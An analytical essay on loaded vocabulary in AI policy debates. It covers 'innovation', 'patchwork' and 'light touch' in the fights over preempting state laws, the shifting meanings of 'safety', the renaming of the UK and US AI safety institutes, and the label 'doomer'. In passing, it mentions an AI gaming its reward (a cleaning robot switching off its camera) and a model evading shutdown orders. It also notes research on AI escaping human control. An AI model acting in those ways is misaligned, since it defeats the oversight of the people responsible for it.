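As an example, Vance said that small companies faced endless legal costs under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and that some had simply blocked European users. Economists have studied the law's effect on small companies, so readers can check this part of his speech. He also said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Hand-wringing means worrying without acting, which doesn't describe a law that requires a company to test its model.

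Three months later Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to a House subcommittee in support of the ten-year ban. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* (2025), he said that Europe had "decimated" its digital industry and now wanted to hobble America's with "innovation-killing policies". He asked whether AI would be "born free" or in a "regulatory cage". He called the ban a "learning period moratorium" that would give innovators "breathing space".

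Thierer's two precedents for a "learning period" have both outlasted their original terms, although the phrase suggests a short time set aside for study. Congress temporarily banned certain internet taxes in 1998 and made the ban permanent in 2016. In 2004 it limited safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft, and it has repeatedly extended that limit, most recently to 2028. A ban on enforcing state AI laws would also have prevented anyone from learning how those laws work in practice.

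Thierer's better arguments don't depend on calling a policy "innovation-killing". He pointed out that laws on fraud, civil rights, defective products and unfair business practices already apply to AI, and quoted the Massachusetts attorney general saying so. Some Democrats were also on his side. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a major AI bill, and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had endorsed a federal moratorium even though he had signed his own state's law.

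Under Trump's order, adjectives like "excessive" have practical consequences. A state can lose money if the Commerce Department decides that its AI law is "onerous" and conflicts with the policy of keeping America dominant through a "minimally burdensome" framework. A minimal burden could mean the smallest burden that still protects the public, or the smallest burden possible. An official who takes the second meaning could call almost any AI law onerous.

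The order also tells officials to identify laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs", and gives Colorado's law against discrimination as an example. A law that made a model say Paris is in Spain would require a falsehood, but a hiring program's ranking of two applicants isn't true or false in that way. Calling the ranking truthful assumes that the program measures merit correctly, which an applicant who complains of discrimination denies. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

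### Which innovation?

In AI debates, "innovation" can mean at least four things: new products, new knowledge, investment, or a larger share of the world market. They often rise together, but a policy can increase one and reduce another. A company that buys its most inventive rival might gain market share and then cancel the rival's best project. A university laboratory that never sells anything might discover why models generate false information.

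Speakers switch between these meanings. Thierer's evidence for the American approach was that the digital economy produced over $4 trillion of output in 2022 and employed 8.9 million people. Those figures measure the size of an industry, not how much it invents. Trump's order cites trillions of dollars of investment. The White House framework puts "Enabling Innovation" and "Ensuring American AI Dominance" in the same heading, and most of its proposals there aim to get AI into use faster. Its section on copyright includes "innovators" among the people Congress should protect from AI, because a model's output might copy their work.

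Safety techniques are innovations too. A way to make a model forget how to synthesise nerve agents without making it worse at ordinary chemistry would be as new as a model that writes better code, and probably more useful to the public. Obernolte said that Congress had to regulate without "undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). His bill requires independent audits, and if it passes, auditors will have to invent better ways of examining models.

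Legislators elsewhere talk in similar terms. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work, and to label what the speakers presented as threats and as opportunities. Competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8 percent of what speakers said about opportunities, compared with 34.9 percent for productivity, new jobs and relief from labour shortages.

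The 37.8 percent is the share of a topic, not a count of the word "innovation", and it excludes speeches about AI that were unrelated to work. It also comes from an exploratory part of the study, in which a program grouped short English summaries of the speeches and the researchers named the groups. They checked these groups against human judgments less thoroughly than the labels for threats and opportunities. Still, competitiveness and innovation ended up as a single topic, as one would expect if politicians seldom separate inventing things from beating other countries.

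People who want rules also care about innovation. Of the passages calling for regulation or restriction, 23.7 percent were about regulation compatible with innovation. Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI was good for workers. Among speeches that took a clear view, roughly 80 to 86 percent of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities, while about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat.

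Someone who objects that a law threatens innovation assumes, without saying so, that the law will reduce valuable innovation and that this loss will outweigh the protection the law provides. A law that ends a product nobody should have sold also reduces innovation in the literal sense, so the person objecting needs to specify what people would lose.

### A patchwork, a light touch and precision

Trump's order is wrong to say that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", because states can pass identical laws, as they largely have for commercial contracts, or no laws at all. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill on large AI models that borrowed from California and New York and added a requirement for an independent auditor.

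"Patchwork" describes a real cost. A start-up that sells a hiring tool in 20 states may have to read 20 laws, which may define "artificial intelligence" differently. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, also worried about a "patchwork quilt of regulations". But the usual evidence exaggerates the problem. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months of 2025, but most bills never become law. Turner Lee testified in September that states had enacted just over 100 measures that year. She called the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis and praises the same variety that "patchwork" criticizes. Choosing between the two terms requires knowing whether states learn from each other's laws and how much companies spend dealing with the differences.

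Objecting to a patchwork of state laws is a reason to want one national rule, but that rule could be strict. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also promise to avoid a patchwork, and their bill would require the largest developers to undergo audits and report incidents. The White House framework would leave the states' general consumer laws in place, though those also differ from state to state. Since the framework would remove only part of the patchwork, the White House needs a separate reason for choosing which laws to remove.

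MeriTalk's *White House Unveils National AI Policy Framework* (2026) described the administration's approach as "light-touch". The phrase suggests skill, and its opposite is "heavy-handed", so it praises a policy for having few rules without showing that few are enough. It also fits only part of the framework. The White House wants Congress to require age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm on services that children are likely to use. It asks for much less on frontier AI, only that security agencies understand the models and make plans. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that frontier AI risks "are not a major focus of the document".

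IBM's phrase "precision regulation", for rules on particular uses of AI, implies that the alternatives are crude. Colorado's original law was precise in this sense, covering decisions about jobs, medical care and similar matters, yet it became the administration's main example of a bad state law. The European Union's AI Act also puts its strictest requirements on listed uses. California, New York and Illinois instead aimed their frontier laws at the largest models, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its intended use. A rule can be precise about the user, the use or the model, and in each case it can be strict or lenient.

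### Guardrails and gifts

Opponents of preemption also used loaded terms. Turner Lee told the subcommittee that AI needs "guardrails" and "accountability". She said the country doesn't have to choose between regulation and innovation, because the two "can work in tandem".

Calling a rule a guardrail suggests that careful companies won't notice it, because a guardrail doesn't affect drivers who stay on the road. That may be true of a ban on using AI to clone voices for fraud. But every company covered by an audit requirement has to pay for the audit, including the careful ones. That makes the requirement closer to a yearly vehicle inspection, which most people think is worth having but know they are paying for.

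"Accountability" can mean publishing a report, submitting to an inspection or paying damages. Under the Illinois bill, an auditor would check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. This would hold the company to its policy without establishing whether the policy is good enough. A legislator who promises accountability should explain who can act against a company that fails and what they can do.

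Critics of the ten-year ban called it a giveaway to Big Tech, and ABC News reports that people in both parties feared Trump's order would amount to "a gift to AI giants". The phrase is accurate in that large AI companies would save money without state rules. It also suggests that they didn't earn the benefit and that they would be the main winners. Vance disputed the second point in Paris, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Thierer likewise worried about "Little Tech".

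Each side accuses the other of helping the largest companies, and which side is right depends on the law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors just after the GDPR took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Google lost less than its smaller competitors. A law that covers every company that uses AI to make decisions about people, as Colorado's original law largely did, could have a similar effect. The frontier laws apply only to developers of the largest models, so overriding them would save those developers money but do little for small start-ups.

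Official statements from both sides on the White House framework mostly passed judgment on it. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". A spokesperson for Newsom told the Daily Herald that Trump was trying to "gut laws in California that keep our residents safe". The claim assumes that the laws work, but California's frontier AI law had been in force for less than three months.

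### Do rules reduce innovation?

The best-known argument that rules can increase innovation is the Porter hypothesis. The business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that companies overlook ways of saving money, and that a well-designed environmental rule makes them look. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that has to emit less may find a cheaper process. Porter and van der Linde thought the savings could partly cover the cost of complying, or even exceed it. Sceptical economists replied that companies have every reason to find such savings without being forced to.

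Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found support for about half of the hypothesis. Environmental rules do lead companies to invent cleaner technologies. They also cause small short-run losses of trade, jobs and productivity, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The inventions don't appear to save the regulated companies enough to cover the cost of the rules. In a separate study, Dechezleprêtre and Raphael Calel estimated that Europe's carbon market increased low-carbon patents among the companies it covered by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their other patents.

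Abiri relies on this literature when he argues that good rules often help innovation, but it applies only partly to AI. A carbon market puts a price on something companies can measure and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce it. A law that required models to pass a test for dangerous capabilities would similarly reward a company that found a cheap way to pass, but a law that requires a notice saying "this decision used AI" doesn't reward invention. EPIC complained that Colorado's new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements", which were the parts most likely to have encouraged new safety techniques.

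The GDPR is a closer comparison, since it regulates software, and the results are worse for supporters of regulation. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, but developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new ones probably means fewer successes. The economists estimated that the law eventually reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

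That estimate leaves out the value of privacy, which was the purpose of the law. Some of the missing apps presumably made their money by collecting data that their users would rather have kept private. Google also tightened its rules for apps during those years, which makes the law's share of the decline harder to isolate. Vance was right, though, that the GDPR had been hard on small companies. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European technology start-ups with American ones and found that venture capital deals in Europe also declined after the law took effect.

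A study of French labour law by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen deals more directly with the kind of innovation that rules discourage. Many French regulations begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, so a company with 49 has a reason not to grow, and less reason to invent anything that would make it grow. The economists estimated that these regulations reduced innovation in France by a little over 5 percent. Most of the loss was in minor improvements. The threshold had little effect on how likely companies near it were to produce major inventions, perhaps because a major invention is worth following the extra rules.

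Thierer blames regulation for Europe's weak technology industry. In his testimony, he called the spread of European rules the "Brussels Effect", a phrase coined by the law professor Anu Bradford. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford rejects the view that regulation is to blame. She argues that Europe fell behind because it has a fragmented digital market, less money for risky companies, harsher bankruptcy laws and more trouble attracting talented immigrants. Google, Amazon and Facebook were all dominant well before the GDPR took effect in 2018, which supports her argument.

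Bradford's argument shows that rules weren't the main cause, but not that they did no harm. Her evidence is a reason to doubt that the United States needs weak rules, but it is also some reason to think that it needs uniform ones. If European start-ups suffer because they have to deal with a different legal system in each country, American start-ups could suffer from 50 sets of AI rules.

None of these studies is about state AI laws, and there has been little to study. Colorado replaced its law before the original took effect, so the state never enforced the requirements that Trump complained about in his order, although companies may have spent money preparing for them. In the same order, Trump said that state laws threaten to "stymie innovation" and celebrated trillions of dollars of investment, which arrived while states were passing more than 100 AI measures in a year. Investors may have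 ignored those laws or expected the federal government to override them, and they might have invested more without the laws.

If Congress adopts Trahan's floor, some states will go beyond it and others won't. Economists could then compare how many AI companies start up in each group, though a company founded in Texas would still have to follow Illinois law to sell in Illinois.

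## Safety: what laboratories and governments mean by it

People who want rules for AI companies usually say the rules will keep the public safe, and the companies say they care about safety too. In 2024, OpenAI used "safe", "safely" or "safety" 687 times in the articles on its website, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 news and research articles that OpenAI posted between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and used a program to count each concept by year. They also read the only 16 articles that contained some form of "ethic", 11 of which used it just once. The article that used it most announced a new head of compliance, and the word appeared there only because his last job was as Uber's "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer".

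OpenAI used the word more often in its research publications, where it appeared in 31 of 180. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety. They think this favours staff who work on technical problems and compliance over social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They also accuse the company of ethics-washing, or talking about ethics to gain a good reputation without letting ethics limit its actions.

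The counts show that OpenAI much prefers the word "safety". They are weaker evidence of a change over time, because they aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, and it probably published far more after releasing ChatGPT in late 2022. Uses of "responsible" rose from five in 2022 to 50 in 2023, and uses of "trustworthy" from three to 32. Comparing words within a single year avoids this problem. OpenAI used "safe" about 60 times for each use of "ethics" in 2019 and 98 times in 2024, but "ethics" appeared only twice in 2019, so one more article could have changed that ratio a lot. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary", yet they counted no uses of "ethics" from 2015 to 2018 and more in 2024 than in any other year.

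Even the figure of seven is doubtful. The yearly counts for "ethics" add up to 16, but if 11 articles used the word once and five used it two or three times, the total should be at least 21. The program may have missed some forms of the word, or the figures may be numbers of articles rather than uses. The gap between "ethics" and "safe" is very large either way.

Word counts don't separate a word's different meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, when OpenAI was hardly writing about government. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it, a "policy" is the program's rule for choosing its next action. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this, but "safety" has a similar problem because it sometimes appears in names such as Safety Gym, a set of virtual training environments.

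Rare use of "ethics" also doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI was thinking about ethical problems. The study counts no uses of the word in 2022, but in July of that year OpenAI published a post about making its image generator, DALL·E 2, show a more diverse range of people. That is a standard topic in AI ethics, and the post's title paired "bias" with "safety". The charge of ethics-washing is odd too, because a company could hardly make itself look responsible with a word it used seven times in a year. OpenAI could have used "safety" for that purpose, but to show that it did, someone would have to compare its articles with its budgets, its staffing and its decisions to release or delay models.

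OpenAI and Google both use "safety" far more than "ethics" in their technical reports. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counted words in technical reports from three companies. OpenAI used "safety" or "safe" 108 times, Google 75 times and DeepSeek once. OpenAI used "ethics" and related words three times, Google once and DeepSeek never. Google used a wider vocabulary elsewhere, and it publishes a yearly report on "responsible AI". None of the technical reports mentioned human rights, but this omission doesn't reveal much, because companies write such reports to describe how a model performs.

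These counts have faults too. Aaronson and Moreno included "account" under "accountability", so a phrase like "take into account" could be counted as a commitment to answer for mistakes. They also left out Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company.

### Five meanings

People who work on AI use "safety" in at least five senses, and a model can be safe in one sense and dangerous in another. A reader can therefore learn little from a company's frequent use of the word without knowing which sense the company meant.

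| "Safe" can mean that the model | A typical test | What a model that passes might still do |
|---|---|---|
| produces nothing offensive | Ask it for insults or gore | Politely recommend the wrong dose of a drug |
| works reliably | Count its errors on ordinary tasks | Give a thief reliable help |
| resists misuse | Have experts try to get weapons instructions out of it | Rank women below equally qualified men |
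| treats groups of people fairly | Compare its decisions across groups | Evade an order to shut down |
| stays under human control | Check whether it accepts correction | Obey a criminal |

The senses of "safety" come from different groups. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more intelligent than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into problems that programmers could study. One was reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. By then, engineers had been certifying the safety of aircraft and brakes for decades, and websites had "trust and safety" teams that removed abuse.

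Because "safety" has more than one meaning, a speaker can promise one kind and get credit for another. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI companies' use of the word with that of safety engineers, who assess a system for a particular use with particular hazards and don't recognise any system as safe in general. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still mistake a bus for a tank in a satellite image. If its maker truthfully advertises it as safe because of the refusals, an army officer could draw the false and dangerous conclusion that it is dependable enough to help choose targets.

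A company can also take credit for safety when it has only made a model more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of models on popular safety benchmarks and found that many of the scores rose with general ability. If a benchmark asks about common misconceptions, for example, a model that has learned more facts will usually do better, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. The company can then announce an improvement in safety that it would have got anyway, which the paper calls safetywashing.

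The improvement may still be real. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes will mislead fewer people, so it is safer in the sense of being more reliable. But the score is not evidence that the company worked on safety or that people can better control the model. A model that knows more chemistry may also be more useful to someone trying to poison people.

### Whose safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that "AI safety" should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on biased hiring tools counts as much as work on biological weapons. They point out that a language model's hate speech and bomb instructions have the same cause, since its training data contained both. They also worry that if "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, companies can praise it while resisting effective regulation.

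This is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, since it would extend the prestige of "safety" to research that has had less of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say openly that they are doing this and give reasons. One of their reasons is that a research community that supports whatever reduces harm most would prevent more harm than one that does so only for catastrophes, but this assumes that the first community chooses well. Real funders would have to weigh a hiring program that turns away thousands of people this year against a small chance of a pandemic, and they might do it badly.

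*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), argues that the field's definition of safety leaves people out, Black people above all. Silva had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

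Silva's method accounts for some of this. The program classified a paper as safety if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put social bias in language models under ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. A paper on how chatbots treat Black users would therefore usually have been classified as ethics, so the absence of such papers from the safety group isn't surprising. Silva admits that the definitions guarantee part of the result, and therefore also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract, whichever group it was in. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in terms of safety. This is better evidence, although it covers only abstracts.

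Several studies found that one kind of safety measure, programs that detect or remove toxic language, harms some racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A company that installs such a filter may make its chatbot less offensive but also less fair. The researchers presented these findings as ethics, so someone who reads only safety research could easily miss them.

Nearly nine in ten safety papers mentioned no harm to any group, since most were about how models work internally, how to break their defences or how to train them to behave. Catastrophic risks were rare too, with only 28 papers mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception or the control of untrustworthy models. These counts don't support Silva's further claim that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake". Black communities may be absent because technical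 researchers tend to write about models instead of people, though this habit could still leave some people worse protected than others.

Silva has a stronger case about company policy. Several labs publish frontier safety frameworks, which state which dangers would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a lab found that its model systematically rejected Black job applicants, most of these frameworks wouldn't require it to do anything. Exceptions include Nvidia's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the one from the Canadian company Cohere.

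Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that specialists need narrow terms, and that Silva needed one to count anything. Aviation safety inspectors check engines and wings. If an airline refuses to seat Black passengers, a different office deals with it, and nobody thinks the discrimination is acceptable because it isn't a matter of "aviation safety". The narrow term does no harm there because the other office has legal powers. A narrow term becomes a problem when nobody is responsible for what it excludes, or when the public takes "safe" to mean safe in every respect.

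More than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations panel would consider broader concerns. They were fairly open about the narrower scope, but they listed the dropped topics in a footnote and kept the title.

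### New names for two institutes

Britain narrowed its work on AI safety too, but it also changed the name. When the government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle also said that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little about bias, and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from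 the start. In that case, the government changed the name to match the institute's existing work and withdrew an earlier promise after doing little to keep it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with the harms the government had stopped focusing on (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) answered that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That programme offered up to £400,000 for projects on bias when it opened in 2023, the same year the government gave the AI Security Institute's predecessor £100 million.

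"Security" suits some of the institute's work better than "safety" did. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. By that definition, work on terrorists and fraudsters is security, but research on AI that escapes human control is safety, because this can happen without an attacker. Kyle kept that research, and he warns in his letter that risks may also come "from the models themselves". A reader who knew only the institute's new name might not guess that it does this research.

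The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticized this as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new name as a sign of "a broader mandate". Birtwistle and the OECD were describing the same change, in which the institute took on work on crime and dropped bias.

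On its website, the AI Security Institute still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and its recent research includes studies of how well AI can persuade people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before their release. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, they add, and it also had none under its old name.

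The American government was more hostile to the old name. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline, which suggests that the old institute was against both. Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but the tasks he gave the centre also dealt largely with national security.

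The centre would test models under voluntary agreements with companies, as the old institute had arranged to do with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It would also look for hidden back doors in foreign AI and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. An agency that tests an industry's products does not usually defend that industry against regulation as well. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating its safety.

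Lutnick also limited the centre's national security tests to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. But people often find out whether a danger is real by testing for it. Requiring a demonstration first could rule out research on systems that don't exist yet, including ones that people might be unable to control.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the name marked a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. The centre's list of tasks partly supports both views, since the testing continued and the centre gained a duty to promote American companies.

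The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). President Trump wants Americans to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. In November 2026 a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might have caused a failure that had grounded every flight in the country. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, has also changed the title of its general page on AI to *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017).

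If "superintelligence" means any AI, it includes spam filters, and people who worry about AI far more capable than humans lose their word for it. A senator who wanted to ban superintelligence would first have to explain that the ban didn't cover programs like spam filters.

Other changes at the centre probably matter more than either new name. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News said officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If politicians can influence the tests and outsiders can't read the results, the public has less reason to trust the tests. Both headlines still called it a centre for AI safety, 17 months after "safety" was dropped from its name.

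### Arguing against safety

Safety is hard to argue against because it means protection from harm. A legislator who votes against an "AI safety bill" therefore seems to be voting for danger, even if she only thinks the bill won't work or will cost too much. People who call a measure a safety measure assume that it will reduce some serious harm by enough to justify the cost, which is usually what its opponents doubt.

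Critics often attack the word "safety" rather than safety itself, or call the people who use it "doomers". Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt popularised the term "safetyism" in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), a book about universities and childhood, to describe a culture that treats safety as sacred and won't trade it for anything else. Some opponents of AI regulation have since adopted the term. It fairly describes someone who would ban a medical chatbot for one bad error without asking how often doctors make the same one, but not someone who has weighed a rule's drawbacks and benefits and decided in favour of it. Haidt himself campaigns to keep children off social media, so he evidently doesn't think every safety rule is safetyism.

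Lutnick's word "censorship" fits only some kinds of safety. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a legitimate political question because someone might take offence does restrict what people can read. Efforts to make AI fair can also distort facts. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had depicted Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Testing whether a model can help someone make nerve gas neither restricts what people can read nor distorts facts. Lutnick gave no example of the old institute censoring anyone, and it had no power to block a model's release. He directed a common complaint about offensive-speech filters at an agency that mainly did other work.

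In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The words "safe", "secure" and "innovation" in its title are hard to oppose. He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the law could therefore give the public a false sense of security. The bill's supporters could reply that new dangers are likely to appear in the largest models first. Newsom's argument was a good way to oppose a safety bill because people can test models to find out which ones are dangerous.

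## Doomer: a label for people and the positions it merges

"Doomer" describes a person, usually someone who has warned that AI might kill everyone, whereas most loaded words in AI policy describe a law or a situation. Listeners can judge whether a bill is a burden by reading it, but when a speaker calls a critic a doomer, they are more likely to think about what she is like than about what she said.

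### From peak oil to AI

In the mid-2000s, people met on internet forums to discuss peak oil, the point at which the world's oil production would begin to fall permanently. Some of them expected society to collapse soon afterwards and came to be called "doomers". Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who accepted the name, advised readers of his website to adapt their homes and to consider not having children. Not every doomer despaired, and Chris Lisle, an Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, told the others to "adopt a positive attitude".

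In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had given up on life. The following year the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe, and commentators began using the word for anyone who agreed. The climate scientist Michael Mann called such fatalism "crypto-denialism", because someone who thinks it is too late to act does as little as someone who thinks there is no problem.

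Mann's criticism doesn't apply to most of the people critics call AI doomers, who want governments to act soon. But a listener who knows the word from climate politics may assume that they have given up too.

AI researchers already had a related expression, "P(doom)", for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It dates from online discussions in about 2009 and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. A doomer is roughly someone with a high P(doom), but people disagree about how high it must be. Some reserve the word for those who put the probability above 80 percent, and others apply it to anyone who is seriously worried.

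### Four beliefs under one name

The label merges at least four beliefs:

1. Extinction is likely enough that governments and companies should plan for it.
2. Extinction is more likely than not.
3. Nobody can prevent it.
4. People should stop developing more powerful AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). That estimate is alarming, but someone who gives it can still expect humanity to survive. Hubinger also works for a company that builds frontier AI, so he evidently doesn't think everyone who sees the danger has to leave the industry.

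Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, holds the second belief and rejects the third. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that he thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone. He started a nonprofit to warn people about this risk, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought nothing could help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closest to the popular idea of a doomer. Yet the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional prediction. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if it is built, and they want governments to make sure that nobody builds it. They can hold the fourth belief only because they reject the third, since stopping would be pointless if it couldn't save anyone.

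Someone can also want AI development to stop without expecting extinction. She might worry about jobs or think a 5 percent chance of extinction is far too high. And some of the harshest critics of AI companies, such as the linguist Emily Bender, dismiss warnings about extinction.

How common doomers are depends on the definition. In a 2024 survey that Alexander cites, Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to polling in Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. If the first belief is enough to make someone a doomer, most people in both groups are doomers, but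 if the label requires the third, hardly any of the people who campaign about AI are.

A speaker who doesn't say which definition he is using can ridicule the third belief and leave his audience thinking he has answered the first. Criticizing fatalism is much easier than explaining why a government should make no plans for a danger that so many researchers give a one-in-ten chance.

"Doomer" accurately describes a person who expects, or at least fears, a disaster, but it also implies that her fear is gloomy and unreasonable. A listener who accepts that judgment has to assume that the fear comes from her temperament or her friends and not from evidence. This is true of some people, as it is of some optimists. But people who use the word rarely argue that it is true, and the only way to find out whether it applies to a particular person is to look at her reasons.

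### Should people stop saying it?

Some people who take the danger from AI seriously have asked others to stop using "doomer", even as harmless shorthand, because they argue that it turns a belief into an identity. A person can read a good argument and lower her estimate of the risk from 60 percent to 30, but if she is known as a doomer, doing so means leaving her group, and her friends may treat her as a deserter. The label also creates a second group, the people who are not doomers, and gives everyone a side to defend. Critics of AI safety applied the word from outside, often as an insult, and it sounds like "boomer", which is also usually derogatory.

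Defenders of the word reply that people need a name for the group, because its members share more than a probability estimate. They tend to have read the same writers and to expect AI to improve suddenly, and some of them spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme. Opponents of that programme are entitled to talk about who is behind it. "AI safety" is too broad because it also covers people who work on biased hiring software, and "AI pessimist" would include Bender. Yudkowsky promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which did not catch on. Some people also use "doomer" without hostility, including staff at organisations that fund and conduct research on AI risk. If the hostility comes from social media, changing the word might not reduce it.

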